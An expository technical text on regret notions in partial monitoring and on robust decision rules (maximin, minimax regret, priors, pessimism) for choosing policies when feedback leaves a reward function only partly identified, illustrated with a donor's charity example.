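In a small game that Lattimore takes from Vianney Perchet, an opponent hides a coin with heads or tails up and the learner names a side. The learner loses 1 if it names the side facing up and 0 otherwise, and it never finds out its loss. If the opponent places the same side up every time, the comparator in ordinary regret always names the other side and loses nothing. The learner gets no feedback to tell it which side that is, so its ordinary regret over $T$ rounds is at least $T/2$ for at least one of the two sides.

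All distributions are indistinguishable in this game. A learner that picks heads with probability $p$ has a worst-case loss of $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 1/2$. The benchmark is therefore 1/2, and a learner that picks each side with equal probability has zero Rustichini regret.

This works only if the worst case is taken over the mixed action, before the learner's random draw. If it were taken after the draw, whichever side the learner drew could be wrong, so the loss would be 1 every round and even a learner that randomises evenly would have a regret of $T/2$. Alternating between heads and tails on a fixed schedule would not work either, because an opponent who knows the schedule can make the learner lose every round.

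### The donor's benchmark

In the donor's game, too, every signal is blank. The food bank is worth 0.6 in both columns, while the health programme may be worth only 0.4, so any chance of choosing the health programme lowers the guaranteed reward. The benchmark is therefore 0.6 per week.

| Policy | Guaranteed worth | Rustichini regret | Ordinary regret if $u=+1$ | Ordinary regret if $u=-1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
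| Always A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Always C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B with probability 2/3, otherwise A | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

A program that always funds the food bank (A) has zero Rustichini regret from the first week, even if the health programme would have been worth 0.4 more per week. The mixture that minimises worst-case ordinary regret does badly on Rustichini regret because the benchmark uses only the bad column, where the mixture is worth 0.467 per week and A is worth 0.6.

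When signals are blank, the benchmark never moves. It can move when signals carry some information, as in an example from Lugosi and colleagues. In the donor's terms, a clinic is worth 1 in a good week and 0 when the week is bad or the clinic is shut, while a safe alternative is always worth 0.5. A cheerful letter arrives after every good week, after 90% of bad weeks, and never when the clinic is shut. If letters arrive in 97% of weeks, at least 70% of weeks must be good, since bad weeks alone could produce letters only 90% of the time. The benchmark is then 0.7, and the learner should fund the clinic. If letters arrive in 95% of weeks, the guaranteed share of good weeks is 50%, and the clinic only ties with the alternative.

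At 90%, the letters are consistent with a clinic that has only bad weeks and also with one that has good weeks 90% of the time and is shut for the rest. The benchmark is 0.5 in both cases, even though the second clinic is worth 0.9.

### How a learner reaches it

Suppose for now that the outcome frequencies stay fixed. The learner tries every action many times and records how often each signal appears. Its estimates contain errors, so there may be no outcome distribution that fits them. In that case, the learner replaces them with the nearest signal frequencies that some distribution could produce. It then plays the mixed action with the lowest worst-case loss.

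The computation is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The learner looks for a mixed action $\pi$ and a number $\lambda(c,\sigma)$ for each action $c$ and signal $\sigma$ such that

$$\sum_a \pi(a) L(a,z) \;\le\; \sum_c \lambda\big(c, \Phi(c,z)\big) \quad \text{for every outcome } z.$$

The right side is an upper estimate of the loss that depends only on signals. The learner can average it using the frequencies it has recorded, and the lowest average it can achieve is $V^*$. Global observability requires an exact equation of this sort for differences in loss. An inequality is much easier to satisfy, since large enough numbers always work. In the donor's game the signals are blank, so the right side must be a constant. It must be at least 0.4 to cover the loss from A and at least 0.6 for B, so the best worst-case choice is A, with a worst-case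 loss of 0.4.

The learner should explore for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, for much the same reason that ordinary regret grows at that rate in hard games. After $N$ exploratory rounds, the learner chooses an action whose worst-case loss is about $N^{-1/2}$ per round above the minimum. At $N = T^{2/3}$, this error adds about as much to the regret as the exploration did.

An adversary that changes the outcomes over time could behave one way while the learner explores and another way afterwards, so the learner has to keep exploring occasionally and revising its estimates. Rustichini proved that a learner can still reach the benchmark in the long run, but his proof gave no usable algorithm. Lugosi and colleagues gave the first explicit algorithms. Their policy combines estimates of worst-case reward with exponential weights, a method that raises an action's probability exponentially with its estimated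 total reward.

### Approachability

Rustichini's proof relied on *approachability*, which David Blackwell introduced in 1956. In Blackwell's games, the payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number, and the player wants the average payoff to end up in a target set whatever the opponent does. Perchet (2013) points out in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences* that the numbers might measure separate objectives. If the target is closed and convex, the player can succeed exactly when every mixed action of the opponent has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the target.

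In Blackwell's strategy, the player finds the point of the target nearest to the average payoff so far, then picks a mixed action whose next expected payoff will not move the average further from that point along the line joining the two. If the player can see the opponent's moves or payoffs, the distance to the target shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$.

A value learner cannot compute its average payoff because it never sees its reward. In *Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring*, Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2011) replace the payoff with a set that contains every value the true payoff might have. The player succeeds if the average of these sets ends up entirely inside the target.

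Rustichini regret fits this scheme if one pairs the learner's reward with the signal probabilities. The target contains every pair in which the reward is at least the benchmark for those probabilities. It is convex because each mixed action's guaranteed reward is a convex function of the signal probabilities, and the benchmark is the maximum of these functions. For any signal probabilities, the comparator's mixed action keeps every possible reward at or above the benchmark, so the whole set of pairs lies in the target. Blackwell's condition, extended to sets, therefore holds in every finite game. In the donor's game, the target is all rewards of 0.6 or more. Funding A gives exactly 0.6, which is in the target, while funding B gives a range from 0.4 to 1.0, which is partly outside it.

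The condition guarantees that a strategy exists, but finding one can take a lot of computation. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2011) gave a necessary and sufficient condition for convex targets when players see only random signals, along with an explicit strategy. According to Mannor and colleagues, strategies of that type usually need an ever finer grid of mixed actions, and the computation per round grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For a class of games in which the guaranteed payoffs have a simple piecewise linear form, their own strategy takes the same amount of computation every round.

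### Rates

How fast Rustichini regret grows depends on whether the signals are noisy and whether the learner's action affects them. *Online Learning and Blackwell Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (Kwon and Perchet, 2017) improved two of the four rates that Lugosi and colleagues obtained. The table gives total regret without logarithmic factors.

| Signals | Lugosi and colleagues | Kwon and Perchet |
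| --- | --- | --- |
| Depend only on the outcome, no noise | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Depend only on the outcome, noisy | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Depend on the action too, no noise | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Depend on the action too, noisy | $T^{4/5}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |

Over a million rounds, $T^{4/5}$ is about 63,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. Noisy signals don't force the slower rates, a question Lugosi and colleagues had left open. Kwon and Perchet's rates are the best possible without further assumptions about the game. Since the $T^{2/3}$ bound covers every finite game, no finite game forces regret to grow linearly by this standard.

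Many games allow lower regret than that. Lattimore found a formula for the exponent in each one, based on how much regret the learner must accept to get information. Let $\mu$ be a prior over what the adversary might do in one round. Let $\Delta(\pi,\mu)$ be the expected regret of a mixed action $\pi$ in that round, and $I(\pi,\mu)$ the information in its signals, which measures how much the signal probabilities differ between the possibilities in the prior. The *information ratio* is

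$$\Psi^{\lambda} = \max_{\mu} \min_{\pi} \frac{\Delta(\pi,\mu)^{\lambda}}{I(\pi,\mu)}.$$

If $\lambda^*$ is the threshold above which this ratio is finite, the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows like $T^{\,1-1/\lambda^*}$, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of $T$.

A rough argument explains the exponent. The learner can gain only a limited amount of information in total before it knows what to do, so it gains on average at most about $1/T$ per round. If the ratio is finite, the average regret per round is then at most about $T^{-1/\lambda}$, which adds up to $T^{1-1/\lambda}$ over $T$ rounds. Setting $\lambda^* = 2$ gives $T^{1/2}$, and $\lambda^* = 3$ gives $T^{2/3}$.

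The same formula works for ordinary regret, with $\Delta$ changed accordingly, but the two kinds of regret differ in the donor's game. When the prior probability of $u = +1$ is 1/3, every action has an ordinary regret of at least 2/15 and gives no information, so the ratio is infinite for every $\lambda$ and ordinary regret is linear. Under Rustichini's definition, action A has no regret and gives no information. Lattimore counts 0/0 as 0, so $\lambda^*$ is 1 and the exponent is zero.

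Lattimore's theorem requires a finite list of actions and, for Rustichini regret, a finite list of outcomes. It gives the exponent in the regret bound but not the constant, which could be large. The bound holds on average against an adversary that chooses its outcome distributions in advance, and Lattimore leaves open how to get one that holds with high probability. His algorithm solves an optimisation problem every round to decide how much to explore, and he considers it reasonably practical for medium-sized games.

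### Two unknown signs

Lattimore constructed a game with nine actions and eight outcomes whose exponent under Rustichini regret is 4/7. Researchers had speculated that the only possible exponents for finite games under this kind of regret were 0, 1/2 and 2/3, as with ordinary regret but without the hopeless class.

Let $x_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$. Two differences matter, $d_1 = x_4 - x_2$ and $d_2 = x_8 - x_6$. Actions 1 to 4 reveal nothing, and their worst-case losses are:

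| Action | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | $x_1 + \min(x_2,x_4) + x_5 + x_6$ |
| 2 | $x_1 + \min(x_2,x_4) + x_5 + x_8$ |
| 3 | $x_1 + x_2 + x_5 + \min(x_6,x_8)$ |
| 4 | $x_1 + x_4 + x_5 + \min(x_6,x_8)$ |

The benchmark is $x_1 + \min(x_2,x_4) + x_5 + \min(x_6,x_8)$. A learner can reach it either by knowing the sign of $d_2$ and choosing correctly between actions 1 and 2, or by knowing the sign of $d_1$ and choosing correctly between actions 3 and 4. The minimum in the other term arises because the signals leave part of the distribution undetermined, and the worst case happens to raise the loss to the same level as a correct choice there would give.

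Learning the signs of $d_1$ and $d_2$ incurs different amounts of regret. Actions 5, 6 and 7 together reveal $d_1$, and each loses only $(|d_1|+|d_2|)/4$ more than the benchmark. Learning $d_2$ also requires actions 8 and 9, which always lose at least 1 more than the benchmark.

With $T$ = 10 million and constant factors ignored, the learner first plays all nine actions about 10,000 times, which adds about 10,000 to its regret and estimates both differences to within 0.01. If either difference exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, the learner can tell its sign and play optimally from then on. If both are smaller, actions 5 to 7 lose at most 0.01 per round. The learner plays them a million times, which adds another 10,000 to its regret and estimates $d_1$ to within 0.001. If it still can't tell the sign of $d_1$, it plays action 3 or 4. A wrong choice loses at most 0.001 per round, or 10,000 over the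 whole run. Each stage adds about $T^{4/7}$ to the regret, and an adversary can force a regret of that order by choosing the signs of $d_1 = \pm 0.001$ and $d_2 = \pm 0.01$ at random.

This game is hopeless by ordinary regret. Lattimore conjectures that the only exponents for finite games are 0, 1/2 and the sequence 2/3, 4/7, 8/15, 16/31 and so on, which falls towards 1/2. He can build a game for each exponent but has not proved that no other exponents exist.

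Few people have worked on this kind of regret directly, as Lattimore remarked in 2022. Several later papers on partial monitoring use ordinary regret, including one by Kirschner and colleagues (2023) and *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* (2024), which compares the learner with the single best action. Di Gennaro and colleagues mention Rustichini's notion, but their own bounds are for ordinary regret.

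### When the two kinds of regret agree

If the signals suffice to estimate the difference in loss between every pair of actions, both kinds of regret have the same exponent. Two indistinguishable distributions can then differ in loss only by an amount that is the same for all actions, and subtracting the benchmark cancels that amount. In the tax-deduction version of the donor's example, $u$ affects all three actions equally, so the worst case lowers each action's worth by 0.3 and A remains 0.1 worse than B.

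Lattimore extends this to every globally observable game that has no *degenerate* actions, meaning actions that can tie for best but are never the only best action. The result still holds if some actions are always worse than the best one. For example, if the donor's program can learn $u$ only by handing the decision back, both kinds of regret grow like $T^{2/3}$.

Lattimore's counterexample has two degenerate actions, and they are the only ones that reveal anything. Its losses run from 0 to 2:

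| Action | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Always blank |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Always blank |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Whether the outcome is 1 or 3, or else 2 or 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Whether the outcome is 2 or 3, or else 1 or 4 |

The learner must find out whether outcome 1 or outcome 2 is more common. Suppose each occurs about half the time. Actions 1 and 2 then lose about 0.5 per round, while actions 3 and 4 lose 2, so every exploratory round adds about 1.5 to ordinary regret. This makes the game hard, with a regret exponent of 2/3.

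But the signals would look the same if outcomes 3 and 4 each occurred half the time. Every action would then lose 2, so exploring would add no regret. Rustichini's definition calculates regret using that worst case, so an exploratory round adds almost no regret whenever outcomes 1 and 2 are about equally common, and the exponent falls to 1/2.

### Imagined losses and timid choices

One can object that this standard penalizes the learner for losses that never happen and so rewards excessive caution. The donor's program gets a perfect score for ignoring the health programme forever. It would get the same score if the health programme were worth either 1.0 or 0.59, even though funding the food bank would then give up a possible gain of 0.4 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. The benchmark also does not depend on how likely the bad column is, so it stays at 0.6 even if the donor is 99% sure that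 the benefits last.

Lattimore's counterexample strengthens the objection. A simple policy achieves the exponent of 1/2 by playing actions 3 and 4 until it can tell which of outcomes 1 and 2 is more common. If they are equally common, it never stops exploring. Over a million rounds it loses 2 million, while either of the other actions would have lost 500,000, yet its Rustichini regret is zero. Action 1 loses no more than action 3 under any outcome, so the extra loss of 1.5 million provides no protection. A learner that stops exploring after about $T^{2/3}$ rounds avoids this extra loss and keeps both kinds of regret near $T^{2/3}$, but this is a worse exponent for Rustichini regret than the simple policy's 1/2.

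The main reply is that no policy can guarantee more. If $u = -1$, nothing the donor's program can do is worth more than 0.6 per week. The imagined losses also bound the real ones. The worst case covers the true distribution, so a learner with a Rustichini regret of 50 after 1,000 weeks has really earned at least 550 units on average, whichever column is true.

That reply justifies using the benchmark as a minimum, which a learner can meet while also trying to do better. It doesn't justify treating all policies with the same Rustichini regret as equally good, as the wasted 1.5 million shows. It also doesn't help when the benchmark is low because of what the designer put in the model. Suppose the designer adds a third column in which the food bank squanders the money and is worth 0.3, the health programme is worth 0.4, and no signal ever rules this column out. The benchmark then falls from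 0.6 to 0.5, and the program can have zero regret only by handing every decision back to the donor.

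## Choosing among reward functions that fit the same answers

The policy with the best worst case funds the food bank every week, however much the donor might gain from the health programme. Other criteria give more weight to the missed gain. The program needs some criterion, because no mixture of A and B beats another in both columns. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) proved a similar result in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* for a policy maker who must adopt a new policy or keep the status quo. If her data are normally distributed and can leave open which option is better, no decision rule does at least as well as a different rule in every possible state of the world.

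### Three rules

Let a policy $\pi$ pick each action with a fixed probability, and let $r(\pi)$ be its average worth under the reward function $r$. *Maximin* picks the policy with the highest guaranteed worth:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in F} r(\pi).$$

*Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest possible shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r \in F} \Big[ \max_a r(a) - r(\pi) \Big].$$

The third rule needs a *prior*, a probability $P(r)$ for each member of the feasible set, and picks the policy with the highest expected worth:

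$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{r \in F} P(r)\, r(\pi).$$

The three rules disagree about the donor's money, and they still disagree if the food bank closes and only B and C remain:

| Rule | Choice from A, B and C | Choice from B and C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | A, worth at least 0.6 | C, worth at least 0.5 |
| Minimax regret | B with probability 2/3, otherwise A; shortfall at most 2/15 | B with probability 5/6, otherwise C; shortfall at most 1/12 |
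| Even prior | B, expected worth 0.7 | B, expected worth 0.7 |

Without the food bank, the maximin policy hands every decision back to a donor who has little time for it. The minimax-regret policy hands back only one decision in six, because B is better than C by 0.5 in one column and worse by only 0.1 in the other. The worst shortfall drops from 2/15 to 1/12 because the comparator can't use the food bank either. The donor may still be worse off. If $u = -1$, the minimax-regret policy now gives her about 0.417 per week instead of 0.467.

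Minimax regret randomises here to limit the loss from choosing A when B is better, or B when A is better. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern in deciding whom to treat when hidden factors leave only an upper and a lower bound on a treatment's effect. Among people with the same observed characteristics, the rule treats everyone if both bounds are positive, treats no one if both are negative, and randomises if zero lies between them. A decision maker who cannot randomise should treat when the bounds add up to more than zero. B's advantage over A lies between $-0.2$ and 0.4, which add up to more than zero, so a program that must permanently choose one action picks B, with a worst-case regret of 0.2.

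Maximin's recommendation depends heavily on when one applies it. The donor's program applies it to the feasible set, after learning all the constants. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that a policy maker who applies it before seeing the data, to every state she considers possible, will keep the status quo whatever the data are. In their setting, minimax regret recommendations do depend on the data but may not be unique. When the data leave a wide enough range of possibilities open, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest worst-case regret, and two of them can recommend different policies for the same data. All of these rules randomise for some data, and the paper identifies the one that does so least often.

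### Measuring what the answers leave open

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) extends minimax regret to many other uses of a learned reward function. It treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward function, and the functions that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set. If a person prefers one course of action to another, the feasible set excludes every function that ranks the two the other way. If an expert's demonstration is at most $t$ short of the best possible behaviour, the set excludes every function under which the demonstration falls further short.

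Kinds of feedback differ in how many reward functions they rule out. In the experiments of *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), demonstrations narrow the set sharply when data are scarce, because each demonstration implies many constraints. With unlimited data, comparisons become more informative, because they can rank all possible courses of action. Observation can reveal much less if the person is still learning what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the person's own regret is sublinear, and shows that in general her behaviour then reveals nothing about her preferences except her favourite action in each situation. An assistant watching such a donor would learn that she likes the food bank best among the familiar charities, but not by how much, which it needs to know to calculate regret.

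An *application* is a use for the reward function, described by a set of possible outputs $x$ and a loss $L(r,x)$, the harm from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true function. In planning, $x$ is a policy and the loss is how much worse it does than the best policy. Other applications include imitating an expert and estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another.

According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods take an arbitrary member of the feasible set and act as if it were true. In the donor's case, a method that happened to take the left column would always fund B and lose up to 0.2 per week. One that took the right column would always fund A and lose up to 0.4. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss, and they call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the application:

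$$I = \min_{x} \max_{r \in F} L(r,x).$$

For planning in the donor's example, $x$ is a mixture of A, B and C, and the loss is the regret per week. Uninformativeness is therefore 2/15, the lower bound on ordinary regret from the two-worlds argument. It depends on both the answers and the application. If the program only had to choose between A and C, the same answers would have an uninformativeness of zero.

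An earlier framework, which Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2023, tests only whether every function in the feasible set prescribes the same output. Lazzati and Metelli object that a learner can fail this test even when the disagreement would cause little loss. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one function and 0.9, 1 and 0 under another. The functions disagree about the best action, but a learner that always takes the first action never loses more than 0.1. In their appendix, Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly say that mixing the first two actions equally is better still, but that mixture loses 0.5 under the first function. By their definition, the second action should get a probability of 1/11.

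### Rob-ReL

No single algorithm can compute the robust choice efficiently for every application. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better a person considers one policy than another. It searches the feasible set for the largest difference $M$ and the smallest difference $m$. Both searches are convex optimisation problems, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a false optimum. Its estimate is the midpoint $(M+m)/2$, and the uninformativeness is half the width, $(M-m)/2$. For B against A, the range runs from $-0.2$ to $0.4$, so the estimate would be $0.1$ and its largest possible error $0.3$.

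In practice the algorithm must estimate the policies' behavior from recorded runs. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, its error is at most $I + \varepsilon$ and its estimate of $I$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. The number of runs it needs grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, and in proportion to $1/(\varepsilon^2 \xi^2)$. The proof requires that some reward function satisfy every constraint by a margin of at least $\xi$. It also assumes that the feedback is correct. If the person gets one comparison wrong, the true reward function may drop out of the set, in which case the guarantee no longer covers it.

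The experiment uses a simulated person, Alice, and a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it, which she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The algorithm, Rob-ReL, has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left over five steps. The true difference is 0.39. Rob-ReL received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single runs. This feedback was consistent with any difference from $-0.62$ to 1.02, so it did not settle which policy Alice prefers. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a largest possible error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary member of the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The simulation used exact descriptions of the policies and the road, so it illustrates the optimisation but doesn't test the estimation from limited data.

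### Robust estimates that contradict the answers

For the donor, the midpoint estimate of 0.1 corresponds to a health programme worth 0.7, but B is worth either 1.0 or 0.4, so the robust estimate is a reward function that her answers have ruled out. Lazzati and Metelli explain this geometrically. If the output is a reward function and the loss is a distance, the robust choice is the *Chebyshev centre* of the feasible set, the point that minimises the greatest distance to any member of the set. This point can lie outside the set, as the centre of a ring does.

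The centre can lie outside the feasible set even when the set includes every weighted average of its members. For example, suppose each reward function assigns numbers to three outcomes, and the feasible set consists of $(1,1,1)$, $(-1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1)$, $(1,1,-1)$ and all their weighted averages. If distance is the largest difference in any one number, the centre must be $(0,0,0)$, because each number ranges from $-1$ to $1$ across the set. But the three numbers add up to at least 1 for every member, so the centre is outside the set.

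How much the robust choice helps depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, the robust choice can at best halve the worst-case error of an arbitrary reward function that fits the answers, as it did for Alice. The improvement can be much larger for the planning loss, which doesn't behave like a distance. Suppose the feedback shows only that a particular policy is optimal. A reward function that values every policy equally also fits, and a learner that picked this function might follow any policy. A robust learner would follow the policy shown to be optimal and lose nothing.

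However, a robust reward function doesn't always lead to a robust policy. If the function makes B the only best action, the program funds B every week, with a worst shortfall of 0.2. If it makes A and B tie, the program can choose the better mixture of the two, but it doesn't have to. To guarantee a worst shortfall of 2/15, the program has to choose its policy directly.

### Regret in excess of the floor

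Since no policy can avoid a worst-case loss of $I$ per round, one can ask a learner to keep down only what it loses beyond that:

$$\max_{r \in F} R_T(r) - T\,I.$$

This settles what Kosoy's weaker bound left open: the comparator acts on the obtainable answers by minimax regret.

The donor's program can meet this target while it is still learning the constants. Suppose it asks about each constant once a week and plays the mixture that minimises worst-case regret according to its current estimates. If every estimated worth is within $e$ of the truth, the calculated regret of any mixture is within $2e$ of its real regret, so the chosen mixture is at most $4e$ worse than the best one. The error after $t$ weeks is about $t^{-1/2}$, so the total excess over $T$ weeks is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Average regret per week therefore approaches 2/15 in the worse column. A program that always funds the food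 bank has zero Rustichini regret, but its excess by this measure is $0.4 - 2/15$, or about 0.267, every week.

A decision rule can improve on treating the current estimates as exact. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, separate the quantities that data can reveal from those they can't. For each plausible value of the learnable quantities, their rule calculates each action's maximum regret over the possible values of the rest. It then averages these maxima for each action and picks the action with the lowest average. This average may differ from the maximum regret at the best estimate, because the worst case can switch abruptly as the estimates change. Applied to 14 trials of job-training programmes, this rule and the one that treats estimates as exact made different recommendations for some groups of young Germans.

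A learner with low excess regret can still lose a great deal, so the target means little unless the designer also reports $I$. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of research on policy choice, says that regret has no obvious concrete meaning and suggests treating worst-case regret as the most compensation a policy maker might have to pay. For the donor, that would be about 133 units over 1,000 weeks, plus the excess.

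### Adding an option

Suppose a fourth charity, D, offers to repeat the treatments in the villages. This is worth 1.0 if the first programme's benefits fade and nothing if they last, or $0.5 - 0.5u$. The largest shortfalls per week are then:

| Action | Without D | With D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | not available | 1.0 |

A program that must choose one action switches from B to A, though it has learned nothing new about either and doesn't choose D. It would pick A in both cases with maximin, and B in both with an even prior.

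If the program may randomise, it funds B with probability 5/8 and D with probability 3/8, and the floor rises from 2/15 to 3/8. When repeating the treatments is worth only 0.8 if the benefits fade, the program never funds D, but offering D still cuts the probability that it funds B from 2/3 to 1/3. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore steer the program by adding options it will not take.

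A defender of minimax regret can reply that the offer changes how much the donor can lose. If $u = -1$, funding B deprives her of 0.2 per week before the offer and 0.6 after it. On the compensation reading, the program would owe her more for the same choice.

This reply doesn't help someone who needs a guarantee that still holds when the options change. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) aims to learn stakeholders' values in a form that remains usable when the available policies change. It notes that a regret bound for one set of policies generally doesn't carry over to another, but an accurate estimate of a person's values does. Its method can get such an estimate from minimax regret by calculating regret over all possible weightings of the person's values instead of over the available policies. The donor's program cannot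 do the same for $u$, because no number of questions would reduce that larger regret to zero.

### Adding a constant

Maximin's choice can be altered by a change in the reward function that the program cannot detect. Suppose the donor will only compare charities, saying which she would prefer if the benefits lasted and which she would prefer if they faded. In the usual model of noisy comparisons, her chance of preferring one charity to another depends only on the difference in their worth. Adding the same amount to the worth of every charity in one of the two cases therefore doesn't change how likely she is to give any answer.

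Subtracting 0.5 from everything in the left column makes A, B and C worth 0.1, 0.5 and 0 if $u = +1$. The guaranteed worth of A falls from 0.6 to 0.1, while that of B stays at 0.4. A maximin program limited to one action now funds B instead of A, and one that may randomise funds B with probability 5/6. The choices under minimax regret and expected value don't change, because the constant shifts the comparator and every policy equally.

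The designer can remove the ambiguity by fixing one option's value in both columns. If handing the decision back is worth 0.5 to the donor whatever the villages are like, this rules out the shifted column and maximin chooses A again. Fixing the value seems reasonable when handing the decision back takes an evening of her time. It would be harder to justify if the columns represented two moral views with no agreed common unit.

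The other two rules also need a common unit. If the donor's comparisons reveal only the order of the options, B might beat A by 0.1 instead of 0.4 when $u = +1$. An even prior would then favour A, and so would minimax regret for a program limited to one action.

### Choosing a prior

Expected value avoids both problems, since it isn't affected by added constants or by options that the program doesn't take. But it depends on the relative probability of the two columns, which no answer changes because both columns predict the same answers. A program that starts by giving $u = +1$ a probability of 0.3, just below the one third at which A and B tie, will fund the food bank forever, and one that starts at 0.4 will fund the health programme forever. Christensen and colleagues make the general point that data do not update a prior on what they cannot identify, so the decision depends on the prior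 however much data arrive.

A Bayesian can reply that minimax regret implicitly uses a prior too, the least favourable one, which here gives $u = +1$ a probability of 1/3. Nobody chose that probability, and it changes to 3/8 when D becomes available. When a prior is stated, the donor can at least object to it.

One compromise is to use a set of priors. Suppose the donor will say only that the probability of $u = +1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The program can then minimise its largest expected regret over that range by always funding B, with an expected loss of at most 0.12 per week. If her range were 0.2 to 0.5, which includes the tie at 1/3, the best policy would again be to fund B with probability 2/3. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) finds that randomising can be optimal under such rules, and that the best plan before the data arrive generally differs from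 the best decision afterwards. A designer who uses a set of priors therefore also has to choose between following the original plan and deciding again once the data arrive.

### The case for regret from reward elicitation

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, defend minimax regret for learners that ask a person about her rewards. They consider maximin too conservative because it optimises for the worst possible reward function, even if every policy does badly under it. Regret penalises a policy only if another would have done better under the same reward function. They prefer minimax regret to a prior because it guarantees that, whatever the true rewards are, no policy beats the chosen one by more than the calculated maximum regret.

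In experiments, minimising maximum regret also led to better questions. The learner asks whether the reward for some action in some state is at least a given number. It picks the reward with the most remaining uncertainty, weighted by how often the current policy or its strongest rival would collect that reward. In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this brought the maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68% of the original uncertainty about rewards remained, measured by the total width of the intervals, so the learner found an optimal policy without resolving most of the uncertainty. After the first few questions, the method also beat maximin-based learners on guaranteed worth, the quantity those learners are designed to maximise.

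A larger problem, allocating computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. The regret-based learner's questions covered roughly 12% of them, and its regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The corresponding maximin learner's questions covered 68%. All the answers in these experiments came from simulated users who were never wrong, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers for later work.

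Minimax regret takes more computation than maximin, which a learner can solve one stage at a time. If the learner solved minimax regret this way, the imagined adversary could use a different reward function at each stage. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, acknowledge that the exact problem is intractable in theory. One shortcut is to consider only policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward function. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, report that a small subset of these policies approximates minimax regret very closely.

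In the donor's case, the program could use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. Once it has the constants, no further question can reduce its maximum regret below 2/15. But it would have to handle her uncertainty differently from Regan and Boutilier, who suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the true value is close to the number in the question. If the program followed their suggestion and the donor wasn't sure whether the health programme (B) is worth at least 0.7, it would estimate B's value at about 0.7. It would then fund B every week with an apparent regret near zero, and lose 0.2 per week if the benefits fade.

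## Comparing only with policies that the answers cover

So far, the donor's program could repeat any answerable question any number of times, but developers often have to train a system on a fixed set of answers, such as a file of comparisons that raters made last year. In this *offline* setting, a question that nobody asked harms learning as much as a question that has no answer. The usual response is to still score the learner by the true reward but compare it with fewer policies. The learner has to do about as well as every policy whose value the answers determine, but it doesn't have to match the others.

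### Maximising a lower bound

The standard method is *pessimism*. For every policy $\pi$, the learner calculates a lower bound $\ell(\pi)$ on the true worth $r^*(\pi)$, then follows the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds are valid, then for any policy $\pi$

$$r^*(\pi) - r^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; r^*(\pi) - \ell(\hat\pi) \;\le\; r^*(\pi) - \ell(\pi).$$

The first step holds because $\hat\pi$ is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because no policy has a higher lower bound than $\hat\pi$. So the shortfall against any policy is at most the gap between that policy's true worth and its lower bound.

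Suppose the donor's record holds $n$ answers about each of the four values she can report. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is a 95% chance that all four averages are within 0.16 of the truth if $n = 100$, and within 0.016 if $n = 10{,}000$. The program subtracts this margin from each average, so the gap for the food bank (A) is at most 0.32 with 100 answers and 0.032 with 10,000. For the health programme (B), the lower bound has to allow for $u = -1$, so it never exceeds 0.4. If $u = +1$, B is worth 1.0 and its gap stays at 0.6 or more however many answers the record holds.

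With enough answers, the program funds A, the maximin choice, so its actual shortfall against B is 0.4. The figure of 0.6 is larger because the second step of the inequality replaces A's lower bound with B's.

A *greedy* learner follows the policy with the highest estimated worth $\hat r(\pi)$. Its shortfall has a weaker bound:

$$r^*(\pi) - r^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; [\,r^*(\pi) - \hat r(\pi)\,] + [\,\hat r(\hat\pi) - r^*(\hat\pi)\,].$$

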